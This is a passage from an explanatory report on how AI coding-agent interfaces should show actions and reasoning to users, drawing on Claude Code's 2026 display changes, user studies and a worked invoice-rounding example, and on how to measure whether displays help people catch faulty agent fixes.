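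Anthropic's test scores are compatible with this. Withholding full traces made the copy worse, but the copy trained on summaries still scored 71.8 per cent. Without that model's score before training, we can't tell how much of the 71.8 per cent came from the summaries. Hiding traces probably makes copying slower and more expensive, which may be enough for a provider. It also disadvantages the provider's customers. O'Shei objects that they pay for the reasoning tokens and need them to trace what an agent did.

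Most product teams can't control whether a model's interface returns readable reasoning, but they can choose a different model. Conklin and North list Kimi K3, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3 among the models that return it. A team whose developers often need raw traces could weigh that access against the quality of the model's work.

### What each reader of the invoice run would see

At the second firm, the ledger has $1.00 and the corrected code gives 99 cents. The developer there should get the complete log, the exact text the model received before the edit, and, if the provider returns it, the trace as plain steps. Progress notes should appear beside the log entries they describe. If the ledger export contains customers' names and the developer works for an outside company, the firm can mask the name columns in the log, but it should then also filter or withhold the trace.

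An employee watching the run needs much less. Before the agent changes the file, her screen could show "About to change how tax is rounded on all invoices", with the file name and a short summary of the plan. If the trace contains "I haven't confirmed that this firm uses it", the summary should keep that doubt, because she can quickly resolve it by checking the ledger or asking a colleague.

When she comes back to a finished fix, the interface should first show her a few corrected invoices compared with the ledger. The tax figures would match at the first firm but differ by a cent at the second, which is enough reason to reject the fix without reading any reasoning. Below the comparison, the interface could describe the new rule in plain words, give the best argument against it, and list the kinds of invoice the tests covered.

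The interface should also link to the comment, but the agent never mentions it, so the software can't detect that it mattered. The interface can instead list all three files the agent read before the edit and open each at the lines about rounding. This would show the comment along with some irrelevant lines. It would also work if the agent had followed a different file.

The accountant who investigates at the end of the year needs the log as the harness stored it, the model version, the messages and summary shown to the employee, and a record of who accepted the fix. She can then establish that the agent opened the comment before it changed the rule, and that the employee saw "Applied standard per-line rounding" when approving the change. If the accountant also asks the agent why it chose that rule, she should not report its answer as the reason.

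## Designing the setting that shows or hides steps

A product can record everything its users need but fail to show it to them if the setting for showing steps offers the wrong choices. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code had this problem in early 2026. Users and a member of the development team argued about it in public, so we know what each side wanted.

### "Read 3 files"

Claude Code runs in a terminal, and its default view used to name each file the agent read. A verbose mode showed much more, including the model's reasoning. In a January blog post, cboone (2026) recommended this mode as a way to notice when the agent was going wrong.

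Version 2.1.20, released on 27 January 2026, replaced the file names in the default view with counts such as "Read 3 files". In the changelog, Anthropic (2026) mentions only that these collapsed lines now change from "Reading" to "Read" when the agent finishes, so users would not have learned from it that the file names were gone.

Developers explained on the forum Hacker News why they wanted the file names back. One had often seen from the names that the agent lacked context, and had interrupted to supply it before the agent wasted thousands of tokens. Another, working on a large codebase where files with "payment" in their names can belong to unrelated parts of the business, wanted to check the first few seconds of a run and then move on to other work. A third had discovered from the display that the agent was reading an SSH key, which gives access to other computers. Someone replied that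 nobody should rely on spotting one line in a stream of output to protect a key. That is right, but without the display this user would not have known how serious the problem was.

A count is useless for all of these purposes. Until April, it could also be wrong, because the display sometimes showed "Read N files" when the agent had only listed directories.

Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team gave Anthropic's reasons for the new display. When Claude Code launched, it could work unattended for less than 30 seconds before going wrong. By February 2026 it often ran for minutes or hours, sometimes days, and could produce too much output for a terminal. Anthropic had tried the new display internally for over a month, and Cherny wrote that most users preferred it.

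He gave no figures, and Anthropic's own engineers are hardly typical users. The complaints aren't a representative sample either, since people who were happy with the counts had little reason to join the discussion. Both sides could be right if most users prefer less text but a minority loses something it needs.

Anthropic pointed the minority who wanted file names to verbose mode, but they found it too noisy because it also showed reasoning and the output of subagents (helper agents that the main agent starts). Anthropic then changed verbose mode to show file paths and moved the rest to a view that opens with Ctrl+O.

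This restored the names, but people who had used the old verbose mode for debugging lost it, and one of them had scripts that depended on its output. Others kept rejecting verbose mode because they remembered what it used to contain. Cherny conceded that Anthropic should probably have renamed it. The Ctrl+O view also got a "verbose" label in April, according to the later changelog from Anthropic (2026), so the word now refers to two different displays.

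The default view also improved. Since 17 February it has shown the current file or search pattern below the count, but only while the agent is working on it. This helps users who watch the first few seconds but not those who look up a minute later.

### The user who could not skim

One person in the discussion, the chief technology officer of an accessibility company, uses a screen reader, which reads on-screen text aloud. A sighted user can glance past fifty lines of output, but this user has to hear them in order. From the counts, the user couldn't tell what the agent was doing to the code, and verbose mode, as the user knew it, meant listening to reasoning and whole files. The file names in the old default view had been a usable middle level of detail. Cherny replied that the revised verbose mode gave only the file paths, as the old default had.

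Claude Code had other barriers. In *Call for commenting on GitHub about a Claude Code inaccessibility issue*, Hinderer (2026) explained that the program draws its own cursor, which screen readers can't easily track, and that three earlier reports of the problem had been closed and locked on Anthropic's issue tracker.

In July, Anthropic (2026) announced a screen reader mode for Claude Code that prints labelled lines in order, without boxes, spinners or text that redraws itself. Anthropic's *Use Claude Code CLI with a screen reader* describes the mode as built with and for screen reader users, and also recommends it for braille displays, slow connections and transcripts.

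### How the setting works now

By November 2026, the single switch had become several.

| Control | What it does | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Starting view | Opens the program in the default, verbose or focus view | Default view |
| Verbose setting | Shows more detail about tool calls, such as file paths | Off |
| Ctrl+O or a click | Opens more detail during a session | Closed |
| Thinking summaries | Shows summaries of the model's reasoning | Off |
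| Screen reader mode | Prints plain labelled lines | Off |

The focus view, which Anthropic added in April, shows the user's request, one line about the tools and the size of any edits, and the final answer. *UI & Display*, an unofficial reference by brewpirate, lists the three starting views. According to Anthropic's settings guide, users can change the verbose setting with a typed command. In the full-screen interface, they can also click a collapsed result to see its complete output.

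Thinking summaries have been off by default since 1 April. Futurism's *Black Box AI* reports that developers at Claude Code workshops in London noticed the summaries were missing and were also worried about how much freedom agents now have. Cat Wu, who leads Claude Code, attributed such worries to poor communication rather than a lack of controls.

According to dsebastien, in *Claude Code Configuration*, hiding the summaries on screen also keeps the thinking out of the transcripts saved on the user's computer. Someone analysing those transcripts could wrongly conclude that the model had started to think less.

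### When reasoning appears and how certain it sounds

A designer also has to decide whether reasoning appears with the answer, after a pause, or only when the user asks. *Seeing the Reasoning* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested all three on 68 people. Each participant checked six simple facts, such as whether Miami is on the American West Coast, and saw an AI's answer and a few sentences of reasoning.

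The timing differed between three groups of 23, 22 and 23 people. Everyone saw both correct and flawed reasoning, and some texts ended with a sentence saying the AI was sure or unsure of its reasoning.

| Condition | Trust in the information, from 1 to 5 | Answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning shown with the answer | 3.92 | 89% |
| Shown after a short delay | 3.91 | 95% |
| Shown when the user presses a button | 4.03 | 88% |
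| Ends with a sentence expressing certainty | 4.14 | 96% |
| No such sentence | 3.97 | 91% |
| Ends with a sentence expressing doubt | 3.75 | 84% |
| Correct reasoning | 4.09 | 94% |
| Flawed reasoning | 3.81 | 86% |

Correctness and the certainty sentence made statistically significant differences, and timing did not. But the experiment was much better at detecting effects of the first two, because each participant saw every version of both and could be compared with themselves. Timings were compared between different groups of about 23 people.

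Putting the reasoning behind a button, instead of showing it immediately, changed trust by 0.11 points. We estimate from the published averages and standard deviations that the 95 per cent interval is roughly −0.3 to 0.5. For accepted answers, the interval runs from about 11 points fewer to 9 points more. Timing therefore probably doesn't have a huge effect on questions this easy, but it could still affect trust as much as the certainty sentence did (0.39 points).

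Sun and colleagues calculated beforehand that 48 people would be enough to detect a medium-sized effect. That is far too few to compare three separate groups, which would take around 200 people if each gave one rating, and probably well over 48 if each gave six.

The study also can't show which timing helps people catch wrong answers. In the researchers' published example, the AI's answer is right even when its reasoning places Miami in California, so a participant who rejected the answer because of the bad reasoning made a mistake. The study had no group that saw answers without reasoning.

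The effect of the certainty sentence is more useful to a designer. The researchers added it regardless of whether the reasoning was sound, and acceptance was 12 points higher when the sentence expressed certainty than when it expressed doubt. Park and colleagues found that rewording a whole text to sound hesitant or confident hardly changed trust, so an explicit statement may have more influence than tone. A summariser therefore shouldn't add "I am confident" to the invoice agent's reasoning.

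### Rules for the control

Actions and reasoning text need separate controls. Most of the people who complained about Claude Code wanted file names without reasoning. One wanted to see the reasoning without full file output, because the model often wrote that it needed to look something up and then didn't. With a single setting for the amount of detail, each of them has to accept text they don't want. The discussion is good evidence that these needs differ, but not of how common each one is.

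The setting should have several levels, since the all-or-nothing choice made the tool so hard to use with a screen reader. Some participants in the study by Sun and colleagues also asked for a summary first and the full version on demand, but nobody has measured whether people with such a display make better decisions. The choice of three levels for actions is a judgement. Developers on Hacker News asked for a separate switch for every kind of event, which would suit a configuration file but not an employee who wants to check an invoice.

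Each level should have a name that describes its contents, such as "Files and commands", and the name should change if the contents do. The confusion over "verbose" is the evidence for this.

Every level of the setting should show actions that are costly or hard to undo, such as sending an email, deleting records or changing how a firm calculates tax, before they happen. This is a judgement, based on a warning being most useful when the damage can't be reversed. Anthropic took a similar view in October, when it stopped users from approving a previously blocked tool call that they couldn't read in full, even if only because the terminal window was too short. Every level should also show failed and blocked actions. The list has to stay short, or people will approve everything without reading it.

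Readers can't tell from the style that a text is a summary, so summaries need to be labelled as such, along with who or what wrote them. This rule is also a judgement, because no one has tested whether a label changes anyone's decisions.

Reasoning text should carry a plain notice such as "This may leave out what led to the choice". The hint experiments are strong evidence that the notice is true, but not that it helps users. People tend to stop reading a warning they see every day, so the notice should be one line next to the reasoning and appear only when the user opens that text. It shouldn't cover the action log, because users would learn to doubt the more reliable record.

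The chosen level should persist from one session to the next. Qwen's *Compact Mode Design* compares the agents Claude Code and Qwen Code. It describes Claude Code's Ctrl+O as a temporary view of the details that resets on restart, while Qwen Code saves the choice. A product can offer both a shortcut for a quick look and a lasting setting. The lasting setting is essential for people who depend on a screen reader. Anthropic lets these users turn on screen-reader mode for one session, one shell or every session on the machine.

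The user, rather than the project, should also control the setting. Since October, a project's files have been unable to turn Claude Code's screen reader mode on or off. Without such a rule, code downloaded from a stranger could change what a user sees.

Hiding a step should never delete it from the log. The display level should change only what appears on the screen, while the harness stores the same record at every level and gives other programs their own stable format. The broken scripts and the missing thinking in saved transcripts both came from tying records to a display setting. The full log may contain customers' data, so the company also needs rules for who can access it and a date for deleting it.

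Finally, users must be able to reach every level and open every hidden step by keyboard. New lines should appear below old ones instead of replacing them, and each should begin with a word that identifies it. The changes to Claude Code support these rules, but following them isn't enough. The accessibility executive asked whether the development team included a screen reader user. A company's team should include one, or the company should at least have screen reader users test each release.

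### Choosing the default

Many people never change a default. In *Do users change their settings?* (2011), the designer Jared Spool reported that fewer than 5 per cent of the Microsoft Word users who sent him their settings had changed any of them. His survey was informal and the software is old. Programmers probably change more settings, but some of those arguing about Claude Code clearly didn't know what its modes now contained.

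An employer's IT department can impose Claude Code settings on every user of a machine, and Anthropic can change the defaults in an update, as it did in January and April. An update should not override a setting the user has explicitly chosen. If it hides something that used to be visible, the program should display a notice of the change for a few days, with instructions for undoing it, as one of the developers suggested.

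Hiding a step affects experts and novices differently. The developer who loses file names notices immediately and looks for the setting. Until she finds it, the agent will waste time in the wrong files on some runs. The employee with the invoice problem would get little from a name like "totals.py" and won't miss it. But if the product hides that the agent is about to change the tax on every invoice, she loses her chance to object, and she can't ask to see a line she doesn't know exists.

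A tool for programmers should therefore probably show file names and commands by default, while a tool for the employee should show a few important actions in plain words. Defaults vary even among existing tools for programmers. Claude Code starts with the compact view and Qwen Code with the detailed one.

One argument for showing more detail by default is that users can then see what they want to turn off, whereas they may never discover details that were hidden from the start. But a long stream of routine lines can make the important one hard to find. Cherny expects to hide more as models become more reliable. This is reasonable for routine file reads, where the chance of catching an error falls as errors become rarer. Reliability is a weaker reason to hide an action that seldom goes wrong but can do serious damage when it does.

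### Asking for the user's answer first

An interface could also make users commit to an answer before it shows them the agent's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this with 199 people who had to replace ingredients to cut a meal's carbohydrates. Some decided before seeing the AI's suggestion, while others had to wait or ask for it. Taken together, these designs led people to follow wrong suggestions less often than when they saw the suggestion and an explanation straight away. However, people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, and the benefit was larger for those who enjoy demanding mental work.

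Later results are less encouraging. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI's help. Those who recorded their own findings first agreed with the AI less often whether it was right or wrong, so they were more cautious but no better at judging when to agree with it. In the LSAT study by Fernandes and colleagues, the delay before the answer didn't clearly help either.

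The interface could ask the employee what the tax on one particular invoice should be rather than ask for her own solution, since she can't write the code. She would look up the figure in the ledger, and the program could then compare it with the agent's result. This takes a minute and tests the fix directly.

An even simpler approach is for the agent to ask her, before it edits anything, "Does your firm round tax on each line, or on the total?" One Claude Code user wanted an agent that asks for a missing fact instead of searching a whole directory tree for it. People dislike being made to answer first, so in our judgement it makes sense to reserve such questions for decisions that affect many records or are hard to reverse.

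### The invoice run at three levels

At every level of the setting, the first firm's interface asks the employee to approve a change to the tax on all invoices before the agent makes it. She then sees one of the following displays. The product's own software, not the agent, produces the ledger comparison.

With steps set to "Result" and reasoning switched off, the employee sees this:

```text
STEPS: Result          REASONING: Off

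AGENT'S REPORT  Fixed the one-cent difference.
CHANGED         How tax is rounded on all invoices.
                You approved this at 10:42.  [Undo]
LEDGER CHECK    Invoice 1041: tax $0.99, ledger $0.99. Match.
TESTS           31 passed. None used an invoice with
                several lines.
HIDDEN          6 steps.  [Show]
```

The middle level adds the files and commands. Here she has also turned on the reasoning summary:

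```text
STEPS: Files and commands          REASONING: Summary

1 READ      invoice.py   [rounding: line 88]
2 READ      tax.py       [rounding: line 42]
3 READ      totals.py    [rounding: line 17]
4 SEARCHED  "tax": 4 files found.
            Not opened: credit_notes.py
  SUMMARY   Written by a second model. May leave out
            what led to the choice.
            Chose per-line rounding as the usual convention.
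            Has not confirmed that this firm uses it.
5 CHANGED   tax.py, line 42: how tax is rounded on all
            invoices. You approved this at 10:42.  [Undo]
6 TESTS     31 passed. None used an invoice with
            several lines.
  LEDGER    Invoice 1041: tax $0.99, ledger $0.99. Match.
```

The full log adds inputs and results. The complete reasoning text is available only if the provider returns it:

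```text
STEPS: Full log          REASONING: Full text

1 READ      invoice.py, 212 lines  [open]
2 READ      tax.py, 90 lines  [open]
3 READ      totals.py, 64 lines  [close]
            17  # Tax: round each line first, then add.
            18  def invoice_total(lines):
            ...
4 SEARCHED  "tax"
            invoice.py, tax.py, totals.py, credit_notes.py
  REASONING Written by the agent. May leave out what led
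            to the choice.
            Rounding each line gives 99 cents, adding first
            gives $1.00. Per-line rounding is the usual
            convention. I haven't confirmed that this firm
            uses it. Going with per-line.
5 CHANGED   tax.py, line 42. You approved this at 10:42.  [Undo]
            - return round(sum(line_taxes), 2)
            + return sum(round(t, 2) for t in line_taxes)
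6 TESTS     31 passed, 0 failed  [open output]
            None used an invoice with several lines.
  LEDGER    Invoice 1041: tax $0.99, ledger $0.99. Match.
```

The comment that led the agent to its choice is on line 17 of totals.py. The full log shows the comment and the middle level links to it, but it doesn't appear in the summary or the reasoning. The middle level also shows that the agent never opened credit_notes.py, which may contain the same rounding problem. If the middle level had shown only "Read 3 files", users could not have found the comment or noticed the unopened file there.

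## Measuring the effect of the display on users

The invoice employee may prefer a display that shows files and commands to one that shows only the result, and still accept just as many faulty fixes. To find out which display works better, a team has to compare the decisions people make with each one, using runs for which the team already knows the right decision.

### Measures that mislead

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a large technology company to judge finished runs of a web-browsing agent. One display listed every step. The other added a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence. People were somewhat faster and more confident with the checklist. But the published figures imply that they accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with each display, and their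 average confidence in those mistaken decisions was 4.8 out of 7 with the checklist and 3.6 without it. The study is too small to show whether the checklist helps or harms, but measuring only speed and confidence would have made it look like a success.

Satisfaction ratings can also mislead. In the LSAT study by Fernandes and colleagues, the group with full traces rated the overall user experience highest but solved the fewest problems. In the exam study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw a full trace judged 56 per cent of answers correctly when they found the trace helpful, and 67 per cent when they didn't.

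People report more trust when a display persuades them, whether or not the answers are right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and concluded that ratings of trust and confidence don't necessarily show whether people rely on an AI at the right times. It also objects to counting how often people agree with the AI or switch to its answer, because these counts don't separate right answers from wrong ones.

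Time spent reading is hard to interpret. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people Python tasks and a coding agent that sometimes introduced a defect the supplied tests didn't catch. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on a task when they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it, but the longer time includes repairing the code. Participants in the web-browsing study had nothing to repair. With the step list, they spent 271 seconds on the wrong answers they caught and 252 on those they missed. With the checklist, the times were 230 and 234 seconds. A soft limit of five minutes may have narrowed these gaps. Even so, a long reading time can simply mean that the display is hard to read.

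Clicks and keystrokes are also poor measures of how carefully users check an agent's work. In the coding study, people who caught a defect spent 62 per cent of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Those who missed it spent 43 per cent of their time not typing.

Asking people how carefully they checked is somewhat useful if a team compares only ratings from the same person. In the coding study, sixteen participants caught one hidden defect and missed another, and they rated their checking 0.93 points higher on a five-point scale for the defect they caught. Self-reports are much less useful for comparing different people. In the LSAT study, participants who said they monitored and evaluated their own thinking more tended to overestimate their scores more.

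### Measures of what people do

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (r) | Right answers accepted ÷ all right answers |
| Wrong answers accepted (w) | Wrong answers accepted ÷ all wrong answers |
| Errors located | Runs where the user picks the faulty step ÷ all runs with a known error |
| False alarms | Correct runs where the user reports an error ÷ all correct runs |
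| Time to interrupt | Moment the user stops a failing run − moment the error became detectable |

A user who can't say where the error is should count as not having located it. Otherwise, a display that makes people give up on the difficult cases can get a high score.

False trust combines the first two measures with the agent's accuracy, a. Out of all the agent's answers, the user accepts a share of ar that are right and (1 − a)w that are wrong, so:

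false trust = (1 − a)w ÷ ((1 − a)w + ar)

Two further measures compare people's confidence with their accuracy. Calibration bias is average confidence minus the share of judgements that were right. The Brier score, where lower is better, is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, with a right judgement counted as 1 and a wrong one as 0.

Suppose the employee judges three fixes and is 90, 80 and 70 per cent sure of her judgements. She is right about the first and third and wrong about the second. Her calibration bias is 0.80 − 0.67 = 0.13, so she is somewhat overconfident. Her Brier score is (0.1² + 0.8² + 0.3²) ÷ 3, or about 0.25, which she could have got by saying "50 per cent" every time. If she had instead been wrong about the third fix, where she was least sure, her calibration bias would still be 0.13, but her Brier score would improve to 0.18. Calibration bias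 doesn't measure whether she is less sure of the judgements she gets wrong, which is a good reason to report both.

In the LSAT study, the average Brier scores of the three groups were between 0.29 and 0.34. Lower scores are better, and participants who left the confidence slider at 50 for every question would have scored 0.25.

### Stopping a run in time

*Failure as a Process* (2026) marks three moments in a failed run of a coding agent: when the error begins, when the agent can no longer recover from it, and when it first becomes observable. Suppose the agent at the second firm changes the rounding rule at step 5 and is due to email corrected invoices to customers at step 9. The log shows the wrong rule at step 5, and the employee stops the run at step 8, three steps after the error appears and before the invoices go out.

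Timing has to start when the error becomes detectable in the full log, not when it appears on the user's screen. If a display hid the error until step 8, timing from the screen would make the user look very quick. The team should also report the share of failing runs that people stopped before the damage, because an average time leaves out everyone who never pressed stop.

A trial should also count needless stops, because agents often recover from errors without help. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,403 errors by agents that operate websites and desktop programs. The agents recovered from 725 of them on their own, in a median of two steps for the desktop set and three for the web set. A user who stopped the agent at every error would therefore often interrupt needlessly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 46 per cent of its errors and the later Claude Sonnet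 4.5 from 66 per cent, so waiting may help more often as agents improve. But waiting is risky when the agent could do something it can't undo, such as sending invoices.

### How the agent's accuracy changes the result

The exam study used an AI that was right half the time. The next table applies the formula to the acceptance rates calculated from that study to show what false trust would be if people behaved the same way with an AI that was right 90 per cent of the time. For the full trace, w is 0.553 and r is 0.76, so false trust would be 0.0553 ÷ (0.0553 + 0.684), or 7.5 per cent.

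| Display | False trust, AI right 50% of the time | False trust, AI right 90% of the time | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 47% | 9% | 39% |
| Full trace | 42% | 7.5% | 24% |
| Arguments for and against | 41% | 7% | 32% |

In this calculation, false trust falls steeply even though users are no more careful. A company that upgrades its model and its reasoning panel in the same month therefore can't attribute a drop in false trust to the panel.

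With the better AI, the displays differ by at most two points on false trust but by up to 15 points on rejecting right answers, so the best one depends on what each mistake costs. If accepting a wrong answer costs k times as much as rejecting a right one, the average cost per answer is (1 − a)wk + a(1 − r). With an AI that is right 90 per cent of the time, the cheapest policies are:

| Cost of accepting a wrong answer, compared with rejecting a right one | Cheapest policy |
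|---|---|
| Less than about 5 times | Accept everything unread |
| About 5 to 9 times | Show the full trace |
| About 9 to 13 times | Show arguments for and against |
| More than about 13 times | Reject everything and do the work by hand |

These thresholds are proportional to a ÷ (1 − a), where a is the share of answers the AI gets right. If the AI were right only half the time, showing arguments for and against would become better than showing the trace once accepting a wrong answer was about as bad as rejecting a right one. If it were right 99 per cent of the time, accepting a wrong answer would have to be about 98 times as bad. The exact thresholds are uncertain because each acceptance rate comes from only about 100 judgements.

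People also behave differently when errors are rare. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous blood cells. The students missed 51 per cent of the cancerous cells when one cell in ten was cancerous, and a smaller share when cancerous cells were more common. A good agent's errors are also rare, so its users would probably accept more answers, both right and wrong. The 90 per cent column may therefore understate false trust, and the last column may overstate how many right answers users would reject.

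### A trial of two displays

Suppose the team wants to know whether a reasoning summary helps employees who already see files and commands. It could run the following trial:

1. Record runs of one version of the agent, including some with known errors.
2. Prepare each run in two versions that differ only in whether they include the summary.
3. Assign each participant at random to one version, and lock the display setting.
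4. Show each person a mixture of good and bad runs in random order.
5. Ask whether she accepts the fix, how sure she is, and where any error lies.
6. Compare r and w between the two groups.

Recorded runs ensure that both groups judge the same model's work, which wasn't the case for the full-trace group in the LSAT study. To measure time to interrupt, the team can replay the runs at their original speed with a working stop button. The team also knows how each run would have continued, so it can tell which stops were needless.

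If the team plants an error by editing the finished code but leaves the reasoning alone, participants may notice a mismatch that real failures don't have. It is better to cause a real mistake, for example by putting an outdated comment in a file and keeping the runs in which the agent follows it. The other runs of the same task then supply the right answers. Choosing only very hard tasks can distort the results. Kim and colleagues picked questions that most people got wrong, and participants who saw no explanation or sources agreed with 78 per cent of the AI's wrong answers but only 67 per cent of its right ones.

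Detection rates also vary greatly between tasks. In the coding study, people caught the hidden defect in 8 per cent of attempts at one task and 75 per cent at another, so every run should appear equally often in both groups. Researchers should also randomise the order of tasks, because a recent failure may put people on guard. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects directly after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between, though these samples are small.

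Participants should not be able to tell at a glance whether the agent's work is correct. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues let people use a web browser, and many simply did the agent's task themselves, which may have made the results for the two displays more similar. In the invoice trial, the team should remove the ledger comparison from both versions. The result would then apply to fixes that the product can't check for the user. A second trial with the comparison restored would show whether the summary adds anything to the real product.

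The participants should be people who would use the agent. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices. Skill made a large difference in the coding study, where beginners caught 17 per cent of hidden defects and advanced programmers caught 57 per cent. Participants also need a reason to care about the answer. A team could pay for each correct judgement, as Palod and colleagues did, and deduct more for accepting a bad fix if that is the worse mistake in practice.

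### How many judgements a trial needs

Suppose the team hopes that the summary will reduce the share of wrong fixes people accept from 55 to 45 per cent. The usual formula for the number of judgements in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real fall of this size. With p₁ = 0.55 and p₂ = 0.45, n is 7.84 × 0.495 ÷ 0.01, or about 390 judgements per group, all of which must be on wrong fixes. Detecting a fall half as large, from 55 to 50 per cent, takes about 1,560 per group.

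The formula assumes that the judgements are independent, but a person who judges one wrong fix carelessly is likely to judge others carelessly too. To correct for this, the team multiplies n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of wrong fixes each person judges and ρ is the correlation between one person's judgements. If each person judges four wrong fixes and ρ is 0.1, the multiplier is 1.3, and the team needs about 507 judgements, or 127 people, in each group. The team can estimate ρ from a pilot.

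The exam study found no clear difference between showing the trace and showing the answer alone, but this is weak evidence that there is none. Each group made about 100 judgements on wrong answers. Even if these had all been independent, the study would have had only about a 30 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 55 to 45 per cent.

Collecting 390 judgements on wrong fixes requires 780 judgements in total if half the runs are faulty, and 3,900 at a realistic error rate of one in ten. But a trial with many errors probably makes people more suspicious than they would be at work. A reasonable compromise is to compare the displays with half the runs faulty, then repeat the comparison on a smaller scale with far fewer errors to see whether r and w change as expected.

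### Reading the usage logs

Once the product is in use, the team will have records of who opened the reasoning and what they did next. But comparing fixes where the user opened the reasoning with fixes where she didn't can show a large effect even when opening it made no difference.

Suppose careful employees catch 60 per cent of faulty fixes and hurried ones catch 20 per cent, whether or not they open the agent's reasoning. Careful employees open it for 80 per cent of fixes and hurried ones for 10 per cent. If each group receives 100 faulty fixes, employees open the reasoning for 90 of the 200 and catch 50 of those (56 per cent). They catch 30 of the other 110 (27 per cent). In the log, opening the reasoning therefore appears to double the rate at which employees catch faulty fixes.

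The bias can also go the other way. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who felt more reliant on the AI used its explanations somewhat more often, while those who distrusted it tended to check the underlying evidence. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". If the employees who open the reasoning are the more trusting ones, they may accept more faulty fixes than those who don't open it, even if the reasoning does no harm. Users may also open the reasoning because a particular fix already looks wrong, in which case opening it would be associated with rejecting the fix.

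Randomising the default avoids this problem. The team could turn summaries on for half of its new users and off for the rest, let everyone change the setting, and compare the whole groups regardless of what each person chose. Suppose 60 per cent of the first group and 10 per cent of the second view summaries, and the groups accept 52 and 55 per cent of faulty fixes, respectively. The default has then reduced acceptance by 3 percentage points. If it affects decisions only by changing who views the summary, the effect on people who view it because of the default is 3 ÷ 0.5, or 6 points. Detecting a 3-point difference would require about 4,300 faulty fixes in each group, so this method is practical only for products with many users.

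Usage logs are still useful for simpler questions, such as whether anyone opens the agent's full log or whether users switch back after an update. Many users never change a default, so an untouched setting isn't evidence that they like it. They may also open a panel without reading it.

The logs also don't record which fixes were right, so the firm has to check a random sample against the ledger. If 15 of 200 accepted fixes turn out to be wrong, false trust is 7.5 per cent, with a margin of about 4 points either way. The sample should include rejected fixes too, so that the firm can estimate how many correct fixes its employees are turning down.
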